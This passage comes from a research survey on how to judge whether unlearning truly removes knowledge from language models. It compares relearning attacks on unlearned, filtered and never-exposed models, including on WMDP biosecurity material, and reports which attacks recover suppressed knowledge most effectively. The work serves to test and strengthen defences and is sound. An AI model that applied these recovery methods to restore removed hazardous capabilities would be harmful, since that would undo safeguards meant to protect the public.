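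### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues compared filtered models, an unlearned model and a new method under the same relearning attack. They trained models with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned each article to one category, and biology, the forget domain, made up 3.7% of the tokens. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed the three neighbouring categories, because articles on medicine or the environment often contain some biology. They made the unlearned model by applying RMU to the unmodified model.

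Their own method, Selective GradienT Masking or SGTM, confines the forget domain to a small part of the network during pretraining and then deletes that part. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (units that let the model draw on earlier words) and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. The training program then treated three groups of text differently:

- On articles labelled as biology, it updated only the reserved weights and left all the others unchanged.
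- On a random tenth of the other articles, it switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, it trained the whole network normally.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero. The method is meant to tolerate labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, a biology passage in an article with another label also tends to update mainly those weights, so setting them to zero removes most of what the model learned from that passage.

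The relearning attack fine-tuned all the weights of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text, at about 260,000 biology tokens per step. The recovery threshold was the unmodified model's loss on biology articles held back from training. The corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so the number of biology tokens needed for relearning can also be expressed as a share of that amount.

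| Model | Steps to threshold | Biology tokens | Share of the corpus's biology | Ratio to weak filter | Ratio to strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% | 1.08 | 1.00 |

An attacker had to give the strictly filtered model about two thirds as much biology text as the whole corpus had contained to reach the unmodified model's level. The model treated with RMU needed about a tenth as much as the corpus had contained, so most of what it had learned about biology must have survived in some form.

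The two filters also suggest that a rough baseline is enough to show that a method failed badly, but that judging a method that nearly succeeds takes a much cleaner one. Switching filters barely changes RMU's ratio, and RMU leaves a large head start with either. The choice matters more for SGTM, because it determines whether relearning appears slightly slower than it is for a never-exposed model or exactly as slow. Even that difference may not be real, since all the step counts are multiples of 25 and the two filtered models may have crossed the threshold only one check apart.

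General damage to the model could also explain SGTM's result. The method made the model slightly worse at general subjects, as if it had received 5% less compute than the unmodified model, and that alone may slow relearning. To test this, Shilov and colleagues ran the same attack on copies of the filtered models saved before the end of training. They chose the copies whose loss on general subjects was closest to SGTM's, at step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one. SGTM took about as many steps to reach the threshold as the undertrained weak-filter model, and its biology loss stayed above that of the undertrained strict-filter model for the first 100 steps or so. General damage therefore can't explain all of SGTM's resistance.

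SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than that of the undertrained weak-filter model, and the two curves met only later. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. The control is incomplete, because they matched the models on general subjects but not on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, where SGTM had lost more knowledge than the weak-filter model and less than the strict-filter one.

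Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, because models as small as theirs are too weak for tests of dangerous capabilities. Biology was also a larger share of their corpus than a dangerous subject would usually be.

### How much the missed text matters

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much a model learns from forget-domain text that escapes the labels. In a separate experiment, they trained a smaller model, with 64 million weights, on simple children's stories in English (the retain domain) and Spanish (the forget domain). Because they knew the language of every story, they could hide the labels of a chosen share of the Spanish text.

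They first needed a scale, so they trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This showed what Spanish loss to expect after any given exposure. Then they trained a model with SGTM, looked up its Spanish loss on the scale, and read off the number of Spanish tokens that would have produced the same loss in an ordinary model. They define leakage as that number divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens:

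$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{equivalent forget-domain tokens in ordinary training}}{\text{unlabelled forget-domain tokens}}$$

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The finished model's Spanish was as poor as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7% of the unlabeled text. Among models with 8 million to 64 million weights, larger ones leaked less.

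A filtered model's leakage is 100% by definition, because it trains normally on everything the filter misses. The Spanish part of the corpus had 718 million tokens, so a filter would have had to catch about 99.87% of it to leave only 965,000 tokens. SGTM reached the same Spanish loss with only 80% of it labeled. In the experiments with imperfect labels, the filtered models' Spanish improved quickly as soon as the filter missed a few stories.

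The scale could also help with relearning tests. A developer who can estimate how much forget-domain text a filter missed could train a few small models with known amounts of that text, attack them all, and measure how quickly relearning gets easier as exposure rises. Leakage can't replace that experiment, because it compares losses before any attack.

### Whether there is one retrained model to match

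Two retraining runs produce different models, so it isn't obvious which one an unlearned model should match. Some researchers have argued that matching a retrained model is the wrong goal.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, base their objection on the order of training. Companies train language models in stages, for example general text first, then instructions, then refusals of harmful requests. Two models can go through the same stages in different orders and end up with different weights. Yu and colleagues studied what happens when the same unlearning procedure, using only the forget data, runs on both. They proved a result for linear regression with more weights than data points, where the procedure is gradient ascent, which means training in reverse so that the loss on the forget data rises. After enough steps $t$, the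 average squared difference $d_t$ between the two models' predictions satisfies

$$d_t \;\ge\; c\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

Here the positive constant $c$ depends on how far apart the models were before unlearning, and the positive constant $\rho$ depends on the forget data and the step size. Since the difference between the two models grows exponentially, they can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

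Yu and colleagues found similar behaviour in language models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, changing only the position of the refusal data, and then unlearned the refusals. When they used gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the refusal data had come first and by only 2.9 if it had come last. In two of the larger models, the order changed the effect of unlearning on mathematics test accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

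This is a serious problem for unlearning methods that ignore a model's history, but less of a problem for the baseline. The proof covers gradient ascent, and the experiments cover that and two other methods that use only the forget data. RMU also trains on retain-domain text, so the argument doesn't cover it. More importantly, a tester who knows the training history can repeat it. The never-exposed model should go through the same stages in the same order as the model under test, with only the forget-domain text missing, much as Yang and Yeung replayed their stream. Yu and colleagues always kept the other three stages in the same order, so all four versions of a model have the same retraining recipe. The objection does rule out a fair baseline for a downloaded model whose developer has not published how it was trained.

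Random variation between rebuilds is harder to eliminate than the effect of order. Yang and Yeung rebuilt their baseline three times for one model from each of five families and compared the losses on individual facts. In the most consistent family, the loss on nine out of ten facts differed by no more than 0.82 nats between rebuilds. In the least consistent family, that limit was 2.92 nats, so the probability of a right answer could change by a factor of 18 even with the same data.

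The usual reply to the objection is to compare with a distribution of retrained models, as the original definition of deletion already required. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) does this for classifiers with a measure called KLoM. It trains 100 models without the forget data and another 100 on all the data, then runs the unlearning method on each of the second hundred. For every test example, it makes one histogram of the retrained models' outputs and one of the unlearned models', and measures the distance between them. An unlearning method does well if the two histograms are close, even though no two individual models agree.

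The organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition suggested training more than 500 copies of a model. Language models are too expensive for this, and Maini and colleagues call it infeasible. According to *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), researchers often repeat the unlearning only three to ten times and start every repetition from the same trained model, which hides the variation from the original training.

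Yang and Yeung's three rebuilds are a compromise that requires less compute. Three are too few to describe a distribution, but they give a rough idea of how much two retrained models differ by chance. However, Yang and Yeung report differences in loss, and the amount of training needed for relearning may vary more or less than loss does. To measure that variation, a tester has to run the relearning attack on each rebuild.

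## Models that behave alike but relearn at different speeds

The easiest way to use a never-exposed model is to give it and the unlearned model the same texts and compare their outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues produced a model that matches the never-exposed model almost perfectly on this test but relearns the forget domain much faster. Their experiment is the clearest case for running relearning attacks on both models instead of only comparing their outputs.

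### Copying a never-exposed model

The experiment had two settings. In the first, the retain domain was English web text and the forget domain was Korean web text. The unmodified model had about 100 million weights and trained on 1 billion tokens of each language. The never-exposed model, or oracle, had the same design but trained only on the English. In the second setting, the models had about 300 million weights and trained on ordinary English text and a synthetic set of arithmetic problems, which included equations and short word problems. Addition and subtraction were the retain domain, and multiplication and division were the forget domain. The oracle got extra English text in place of the multiplication and division.

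Lee and colleagues then used distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Distillation adjusts the student's weights to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

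Here $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. The sum is zero only if the two probabilities are equal for every token.

Two student models learned to match the oracle's outputs. One started as the unmodified model, whose weights already encoded Korean or multiplication, and the other started from random weights. Both trained on text from both domains, so they also learned to respond to Korean the way a model without any Korean would. For both students, the divergence from the oracle fell to nearly zero.

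Finally, the researchers trained the oracle and both students on the forget domain for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens in the language setting and 2 million in the arithmetic setting. They tried ten learning rates and kept the best result at each check. The student that started as the unmodified model relearned quickly, while the student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. This was true at every learning rate, as well as for the best results.

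The student with random starting weights had the same teacher and texts as the other student and ended up with nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must come from their starting weights. This student also helps with a weakness of the language baseline. The oracle had trained on only half as many tokens as the unmodified model, so it might have relearned slowly just because it had less training. But the student with random starting weights trained on text in both languages and still relearned no faster than the oracle.

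Under the strongest attack, the oracle reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division, even though it had never seen a multiplication problem before the attack. The unmodified model scored about 87%. Without the oracle for comparison, an unlearned model that climbed from zero to 50% would seem to have recovered more than half of what it had lost.

### Why the outputs don't reveal the head start

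A toy example shows how two models can give the same answers but learn at different speeds. Each model is a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that outputs $abx$ for an input $x$. Suppose the knowledge in question is that the output should equal the input, which requires $ab = 1$. The unlearned network has $b = 1$ and $a = 0$, and the never-exposed network has $b = 0.01$ and $a = 0$. Both output zero for every input.

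In the first training step, the change in $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the effect of that change on the output is also proportional to $b$. Unlearning set $a$ to zero but left $b$ unchanged, so the unlearned network's output moves $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ times as far.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proves more generally that a model can match a retrained model's outputs perfectly without matching its internal activations. The theorem, which the paper calls modest, shows only that such pairs of models can exist. The distillation experiment shows that ordinary training produces them. Similarly, some of the models in Yu and colleagues' unlearning experiments started with almost identical predictions but later diverged.

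Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested whether leftover knowledge can be found by looking inside a model, without any attack, using models whose contents were known. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then made them unlearn some of the cities while keeping the lower layers frozen, so whatever those layers encoded about the cities was still there. For each test, Kaleem calculated how often a randomly chosen fact scores higher in one model than in another, where 0.5 means that the test doesn't distinguish the models. Direct and reworded questions hardly distinguished the frozen-layer models from a never-exposed one (0.51 to 0.58). Relearning did better (0.65 to 0.80), and so did linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the city from the activations.

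But in models that Kaleem had unlearned in the usual way, the probes missed a difference that the relearning test detected. For Qwen3-0.6B treated with RMU, the probes scored 0.50 to 0.54 against the never-exposed model, as if the facts were gone, while the relearning test scored 0.82. With negative preference optimisation, another common method, the relearning test scored only about 0.6 on the same model, so the evidence for that method is weaker. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one never-exposed model, so the chance variation between such models is unknown.

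One output test in *Compared to What?* did catch every unlearned model, because all of them gave the forgotten city a far lower probability than the never-exposed model did. In GPT-2 Small, the average log probability of the right city was −9 nats for the never-exposed model and −33 or lower after negative preference optimisation. Lack of exposure to a person wouldn't make the probability of their real birthplace so low. The test is useful and easy to run, but it works because current methods push the probability down too far. The first student in the distillation experiment would presumably pass it, because its training had matched its probabilities to the oracle's. Yang and Yeung likewise found that a deliberate suppression of fixed size got past their output tests in a quarter of cases. An output test can therefore show that a model was unlearned badly, but not that it was unlearned well.

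Comparing a model's internal features with those of a retrained model may be more informative. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) reports that the more these features differed, the further the model's forget-domain accuracy was from the retrained model's after partial relearning. Correcting the feature mismatch reduced this accuracy gap. Comparing features could avoid the need for some relearning runs, though it still requires a retrained model.

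### Unlearning before distilling

A developer who has an oracle can release it, so copying one is only useful as an experiment. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model and distilled that model into a randomly initialized network, a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill. They made the unlearned models with RMU, gradient difference and maximum entropy. Gradient difference raises the loss on forget-domain text while lowering it on retain-domain text. Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-domain text.

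The student learns only from the teacher's outputs. In the language setting, maximum entropy raised the teacher's Korean loss from 3.47 to 12.38 nats, about what a model would get by guessing evenly among the tokenizer's roughly 256,000 tokens. English loss rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The teacher's outputs on Korean text contained almost nothing a student could learn from, though its weights may still have encoded plenty of Korean.

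In both settings, the distilled models relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the oracle. RMU did worst in arithmetic, where its teacher still solved 6.8% of the forget-domain problems and only 62% of the retain-domain ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the maximum-entropy teacher. A teacher that suppresses the forget domain poorly, or has lost much of the retain domain, seems to be a poor starting point.

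The method resembles filtering because the unlearned teacher in effect determines, for each text, whether its knowledge passes to the student. One advantage over filtering is that the unlearning step needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The developer can also test and improve the teacher before running the distillation, whereas the effect of a filter only becomes clear after pretraining.

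But distillation can transmit more than a developer intends. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers trained on test questions passed some of the benefit to their students through unrelated data. Every student improved on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, even those trained only on number sequences generated by their teacher. A network with random weights couldn't learn to read the questions from number sequences, so these students must have been pretrained. The result doesn't contradict the relearning experiments, but it is a reason to be careful when the student doesn't start with random weights.

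### Buying robustness with compute

Distilling into a random network takes about as many training steps as pretraining did. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues devised UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, which damages the unlearned model's weights only partly and then repairs the model. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

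where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the unlearned model's weights and $N$ for random weights like those of a new network. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives noise at 6% of the usual starting size. With both set to 1, nothing remains of the old weights.

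The damaged model then becomes the student, and the undamaged unlearned model is the teacher. Distillation continues until the student has regained 95% of the teacher's retain-domain performance or has gone through the pretraining data once.

More damage made both relearning and repair take longer. In the language setting, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than the amount of shrinking. Closing half the gap between ordinary unlearning and the never-exposed model, measured by the robustness fraction described earlier, took roughly 30% of the compute needed for retraining. Lee and colleagues report that at the strongest setting, UNDO matched the never-exposed model's robustness with 60–80% of the retraining compute.

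The compute comparison for UNDO uses training steps, which leaves out the work of running the teacher and the original pretraining. For a developer who already has an unmodified model, using 60–80% of the compute is a modest saving over starting again. A developer who has not yet trained a model and has a good filter would do better to filter. UNDO makes most sense for a company that was going to distil its model anyway, as many do to get a smaller and cheaper one.

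### The test on Gemma

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights, using the WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. The results were weaker. Google had trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, and the researchers had neither that corpus nor the compute to use much of it. They distilled on 300 million tokens of other text, 0.015% of the original amount.

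This was too little to repair heavy damage. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After distillation it scored 49% with $\alpha = 0.25$, 37% with $\alpha = 0.35$, and 25%, no better than guessing, with $\alpha = 0.6$. The main comparison therefore used $\alpha = 0.25$.

UNDO slowed relearning on both subjects, whether the teacher came from RMU or maximum entropy. But it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 points on average, and other methods balanced general ability and robustness about as well. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation and expect companies with more compute and the original data to do better. This is plausible, since at $\alpha = 0.6$ the repair had taken about 35% of the pretraining corpus in the language setting and 20% in arithmetic, but they have not shown it on a model of this kind.

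The Gemma test also had no oracle, because nobody had pretrained Gemma-2-2B without the hazardous material. The experiment can show that UNDO resists relearning better than the unlearned model it started from. It can't show how close UNDO comes to a model without the knowledge, or how much of the resistance comes from the general damage that lowered the MMLU score.

### Can cheap unlearning be robust?

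Bruce Lee, the first author, later drew a pessimistic conclusion from this work in the essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Lee argues that training builds weights that support many behaviours at once, rather than storing each capability in a separate place. Removing one capability therefore means rebuilding much of that shared structure, and the compute required depends on how much has to change. Methods that use little compute leave the structure in place, so a short fine-tuning run can restore the capability. Lee suspects that no method applied after training will be robust without using a lot of compute. On this view, robust removal requires substantial damage to the network, but such damage doesn't guarantee it.

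Lee presents this as a personal view and admits having no formal argument that weights unlearned with little compute must remain quick to relearn what was removed. Suppression that takes little compute may also be enough against a weak attacker. Lee is pessimistic about ordinary networks, not ones that developers have trained with later removal in mind, as with SGTM.

Results from existing methods mostly support Lee. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, including RMU and the paper's own K-FADE, and none was robust to 200 steps of fine-tuning. The only control was the original model, but in their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues found that RMU also leaves a model with a large head start in relearning over a filtered model. These results don't prove that a better method is impossible.

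Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, think the failures instead occur because unlearning is too imprecise. When they unlearned the fact that the capital of France is Paris, the same update weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, because the two sentences produce very similar activations. An attacker who trains on other facts repairs the shared parts, which also restores the forgotten fact. CIR keeps its updates away from these shared parts and takes less than 3 GPU-seconds per fact.

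Their most interesting evidence comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack. The attack usually reversed the unlearning that happened after loss on retain-domain text had risen by 0.1%, but not the unlearning before that point. If that holds generally, robust unlearning needs to do very little damage to performance on retain-domain text, which is nearly the opposite of what Lee says.

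This may not hold generally. Sondej and Yang report that CIR lowered accuracy after the attack over 30 times as much as the best rival method. Since accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, the rival lowered it by about 3 points at most. Xiao and colleagues later found that CIR on its own still allows some recovery. Neither comparison includes a never-exposed model.

*Distance Is Not Enough* includes a never-exposed baseline. Its method, Forget-Retain Pruning, sets to zero the weights that matter more for forget-domain text than for retain-domain text. This takes very little compute, because finding those weights only requires running sample texts through the model. The researchers tested the method on TOFU's invented authors with Llama-3.2-1B. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when more of the forgotten answers can be drawn out of the model, and averaged the results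 of three attacks.

| Model | Extraction strength after attack | General utility after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed | 0.072 | 0.591 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, strong | 0.085 | 0.444 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, gentler | 0.157 | 0.517 |
| RMU | 0.525 | 0.594 |

The strong version comes close to the never-exposed model's robustness but loses a quarter of its general utility. The gentler version keeps more utility but is less robust. This fits Lee's view that robustness requires damage, which must then be repaired. But where the damage falls also matters. Across the working models in the study, how far the weights had moved predicted recovery poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A score for whether the changes had hit the weights specific to the forget domain predicted it better, at −0.78. Damage targeted at those weights might therefore need much less repair than UNDO's, which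 shrinks every weight alike.

The size of the forget domain probably matters too. Korean made up half of the unmodified model's training data in the distillation experiment, and a dangerous subject would make up far less of a real corpus. Lee argues that the compute needed for removal depends on how much structure has to change. If so, a narrow subject should take less compute to remove than a language. The most encouraging results for low-compute methods concern separate facts, such as the details of an invented author's life. None of these studies shows a low-compute method that removes a broad skill, preserves general ability and leaves a model that relearns the skill as slowly as a never-exposed model does.

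## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

Training an unlearned model on the forget set can recover facts that were still in the weights, but it can also teach those facts afresh. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests add so much new information that they re-teach the model, and that this casts doubt on published findings that unlearning is shallow.

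Besides running the same attack on a never-exposed model, a tester can choose training data that cannot teach the tested facts.

| Attacker's training data | Expected effect on a never-exposed model | Meaning of a rise in the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| The tested facts, or paraphrases of them | It learns them at the speed of new material | Evidence of recovery only if the rise is faster or larger |
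| Other forget-domain facts that don't give the tested ones away | It stays near the level of guessing | Recovery, or repair of a damaged model |
| Retain-domain or unrelated text | It stays about where it was | Recovery, or repair of a damaged model |

If the training data contain no information about the tested facts, the tester can often do without a never-exposed model. But using such a model is the most direct way to check the data for that information.

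### Testing on facts the attacker did not have

Deeb and Roger (2024) developed a test of this kind in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* because they distrusted relearning time. They wrote that the main problem with relearning time was the lack of a reliable baseline.

They began with a definition of removal. Let $\theta$ be a model's weights before unlearning, $U$ the unlearning procedure, and $Y$ the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if

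$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would have been the same apart from chance. A never-exposed model meets this condition automatically, provided that nothing else in its training data gives the answer away.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They divided a set of unrelated facts into five groups of 157, unlearned all five, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. If unlearning only trained the model to withhold answers of this kind, retraining on four groups should also bring back the fifth. If unlearning removed the facts, retraining on the four groups won't help with the fifth.

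Their main measure was the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

In tests on Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate was at least 88% after unlearning with RMU, gradient difference, or training on wrong answers, as long as unlearning had lowered retain accuracy by no more than 5%. The facts came from pretraining and included the years of twentieth-century events and answers to WMDP questions. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25%, accuracy on the held-out years was still high after retraining.

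The recovery rate has no correction for guessing. If the original model scores 60% on four-choice questions, a model that guesses at random and scores 25% has a recovery rate of 42%. The reported 88% is far above that, but a rate near 40% might mean no recovery.

To check that the attack doesn't teach the held-out facts, Deeb and Roger used invented people with random birth years. One person's birth year can't be inferred from another's, so a never-exposed model can learn only superficial features of the training groups, such as the form of the questions. A model that had never been taught any of the birthdays scored 31.2% on the held-out group. This was the best result from several learning rates and training lengths, so luck could explain why it was slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

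They also tested whether the attack can recover knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They first taught a model the birthdays while keeping the upper half of its layers frozen. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays while keeping the lower half frozen, so that anything stored there would remain. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

The facts from pretraining had no never-exposed baseline, because that would have required a version of Llama 3 trained without any text about the events. Interpreting the 88% as recovered knowledge therefore depends on the argument that the facts are independent, which is convincing for the years of unrelated events.

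After ordinary unlearning of the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 26%, so those two methods may have removed most of what fine-tuning had added. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on facts learned in fine-tuning can overestimate robustness, and their warning also applies to tests on TOFU's invented authors.

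### Later held-out tests

In *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, Luong and Chen (2026) combined held-out facts with a never-exposed model. They made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors, fine-tuned it on five of them, and tested it on the other five. Besides extraction strength, they measured ROUGE-L, which is how much of the right answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. Their method, SHIFT, estimates what a never-exposed model would predict and trains the unlearned model towards those predictions.

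| Model | Extraction strength before | Extraction strength after | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.684 | 0.316 | 0.831 | 0.537 |
| Never-exposed | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.372 | 0.353 |
| RMU | 0.029 | 0.195 | 0.116 | 0.436 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.029 | 0.085 | 0.000 | 0.290 |
| SHIFT | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.365 | 0.365 |

The never-exposed model hardly changed, so training on five authors taught it almost nothing about the other five. RMU's extraction strength rose well above the never-exposed level, which is good evidence of leftover knowledge.

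The gradient-ascent model shows why the control is useful even when the facts are independent. Its ROUGE-L score rose from zero to 0.290 after the attack, but the never-exposed model scores 0.353 without any training on these authors, because answers to such questions share a lot of ordinary wording. The attack probably raised the score by restoring the broken model's ability to write sentences.

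Fine-tuning the unmodified model on some authors cut its extraction strength on the held-out authors by more than half. A longer attack can therefore hide leftover knowledge by making the model forget it. RMU's scores differed from those of the equally attacked never-exposed model by an average of 0.104 after the weakest attack, but by only 0.027 after the strongest, which used three passes instead of one and twice the learning rate. A tester who ran only the strongest attack would have thought RMU much closer to the never-exposed model. Testers should measure held-out performance throughout the attack, and also attack the unmodified model to see how much knowledge the attack destroys.

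Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, used real facts that a model had learned in pretraining. They wrote 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a fact as known if the model answered any of 15 rewordings correctly, with or without other questions in the prompt. By this measure, Llama-3.2-3B knew 76% of the facts. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea" to questions about the topics it should forget, while keeping its other predictions close to the original ones.

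After making the model unlearn all five topics, the researchers retrained it on two and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered three questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and nine after 1,000. In another experiment, they made the model unlearn only the 20 Salem questions, then retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. It answered none of the other 18 correctly after retraining on two, one of the other 15 after retraining on five, and one of the other ten after retraining on ten.

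These low scores are encouraging, and a never-exposed control matters less here than it would for high scores because there is little recovery to explain. However, one right answer out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%. A low score also doesn't prove removal. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact is hidden in a separate part of the network, training on some facts may not uncover the others.

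### Recovery from retained data alone

An attack can also leave out the forget domain entirely. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. They chose 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 as the forget set. A model retrained without these pictures classified just under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods reduced the original model's accuracy on them to about the same level.

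The researchers then fine-tuned the models only on the retained images. The retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten images stayed almost the same, but that of several unlearned models rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. Since the same fine-tuning did not help the retrained model, the unlearned models must have kept something from their earlier training.

On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the retrained model fell from 67.5% to 63.5% after the same kind of attack. A model unlearned with SCRUB, an established method, rose from 85.7% to 93.4%. The researchers' most resistant method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, fell from 84.4% to 73.9%, still about ten points above the retrained model.

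Fine-tuning on new images from the same source worked less well than fine-tuning on the retained images themselves. This suggests the original training linked the retained and forgotten images in the weights, so restoring the model's fit to the retained images also restored part of its fit to the forgotten ones.

Benign relearning is the return of a language model's forgotten knowledge after training on harmless data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models either on 200 general-knowledge questions or on their retain set, which covers neighbouring topics such as the Apollo 11 mission. Unlearning with gradient difference had reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts to 2%. Fine-tuning raised it to 51% with the general questions and 53% with the retain set. A model can't learn who was executed in Salem from questions about biology or sport, so it must have kept many of the facts it seemed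 to have forgotten.

JensUn was much more resistant to relearning from the general questions, but relearning from the retain set raised its accuracy from zero to 23%. When the researchers doubled the number of unlearning steps, accuracy after either attack was only 3%.

*Distance Is Not Enough* reports extraction strength on TOFU after attacks with three kinds of data, with a never-exposed model for comparison:

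| Model | Before attack | Retain data only | Forget data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, never-exposed | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, never-exposed | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

The never-exposed models changed little under any of the attacks, even those that used data from the forget set. The attacks were evidently too short to teach much, so the rise to 0.742 or 0.755 must come almost entirely from recovered knowledge.

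Training on retain data alone recovered so little from the larger RMU model that a tester who tried nothing else might have thought the method fairly robust. *Distance Is Not Enough* gives a possible reason. In a linear layer, a weight's gradient is proportional to its input activation. If only forget-domain text activates an input, training on retain data barely changes the weights attached to it, so the changes from unlearning remain. Training on forget-domain text activates the input and can undo those changes.

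A large rise after training on retain data is strong evidence of leftover knowledge, but a flat curve is weak evidence of removal. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) found that vulnerability to relearning on forget-domain data differs substantially from vulnerability to fine-tuning on other domains.

### How far a never-exposed model answers the criticism

Feng and colleagues propose that tests should inject as little new information as possible and account for the downstream task. Comparison with a never-exposed model instead measures how much the attack teaches. In the smaller Llama model, training on forget data raised extraction strength by 0.017 in the never-exposed model and by 0.315 in the RMU model, so the gain from teaching was about 5% of RMU's rise. In the larger model, it was about a quarter, because RMU's rise was much smaller.

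Such percentages are rough, because they are accurate only if the attack teaches both models equally well. Damage may slow an unlearned model's learning, and leftover features may speed it up, so the gap between the models doesn't show how many facts survived. Testing on held-out facts measures this better, because the attack gives neither model the answers.

The control also becomes less informative as the attack teaches more. If both models end at 90%, the unlearned model may have retained all of the knowledge or none of it. The tester can use scores from earlier in the attack, when the never-exposed model had learned little, or repeat the attack with less data. Both options are in line with the advice of Feng and colleagues to inject little information.

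Another objection is that many tests rely on spurious correlations. Comparison with a never-exposed model only partly solves this problem, so the tester still needs better questions. If both models can learn a trick such as choosing the longest answer, the comparison cancels some of the effect. But one model may learn the trick sooner, and then the gap between them reflects the trick instead of the knowledge.

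### When held-out facts are related or guessable

A held-out test fails if the training facts reveal the tested ones. In an early version of their experiment, Deeb and Roger accidentally gave a few of the invented people the same name but different birthdays. Retraining then recovered the information after unlearning. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced them. Most of the recovery then disappeared for two of the three methods, which changed the conclusion.

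Real benchmarks contain many overlapping questions. WMDP has two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and others that apply one skill to slightly different pieces of code. To get a set with little overlap, Deeb and Roger filtered the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785.

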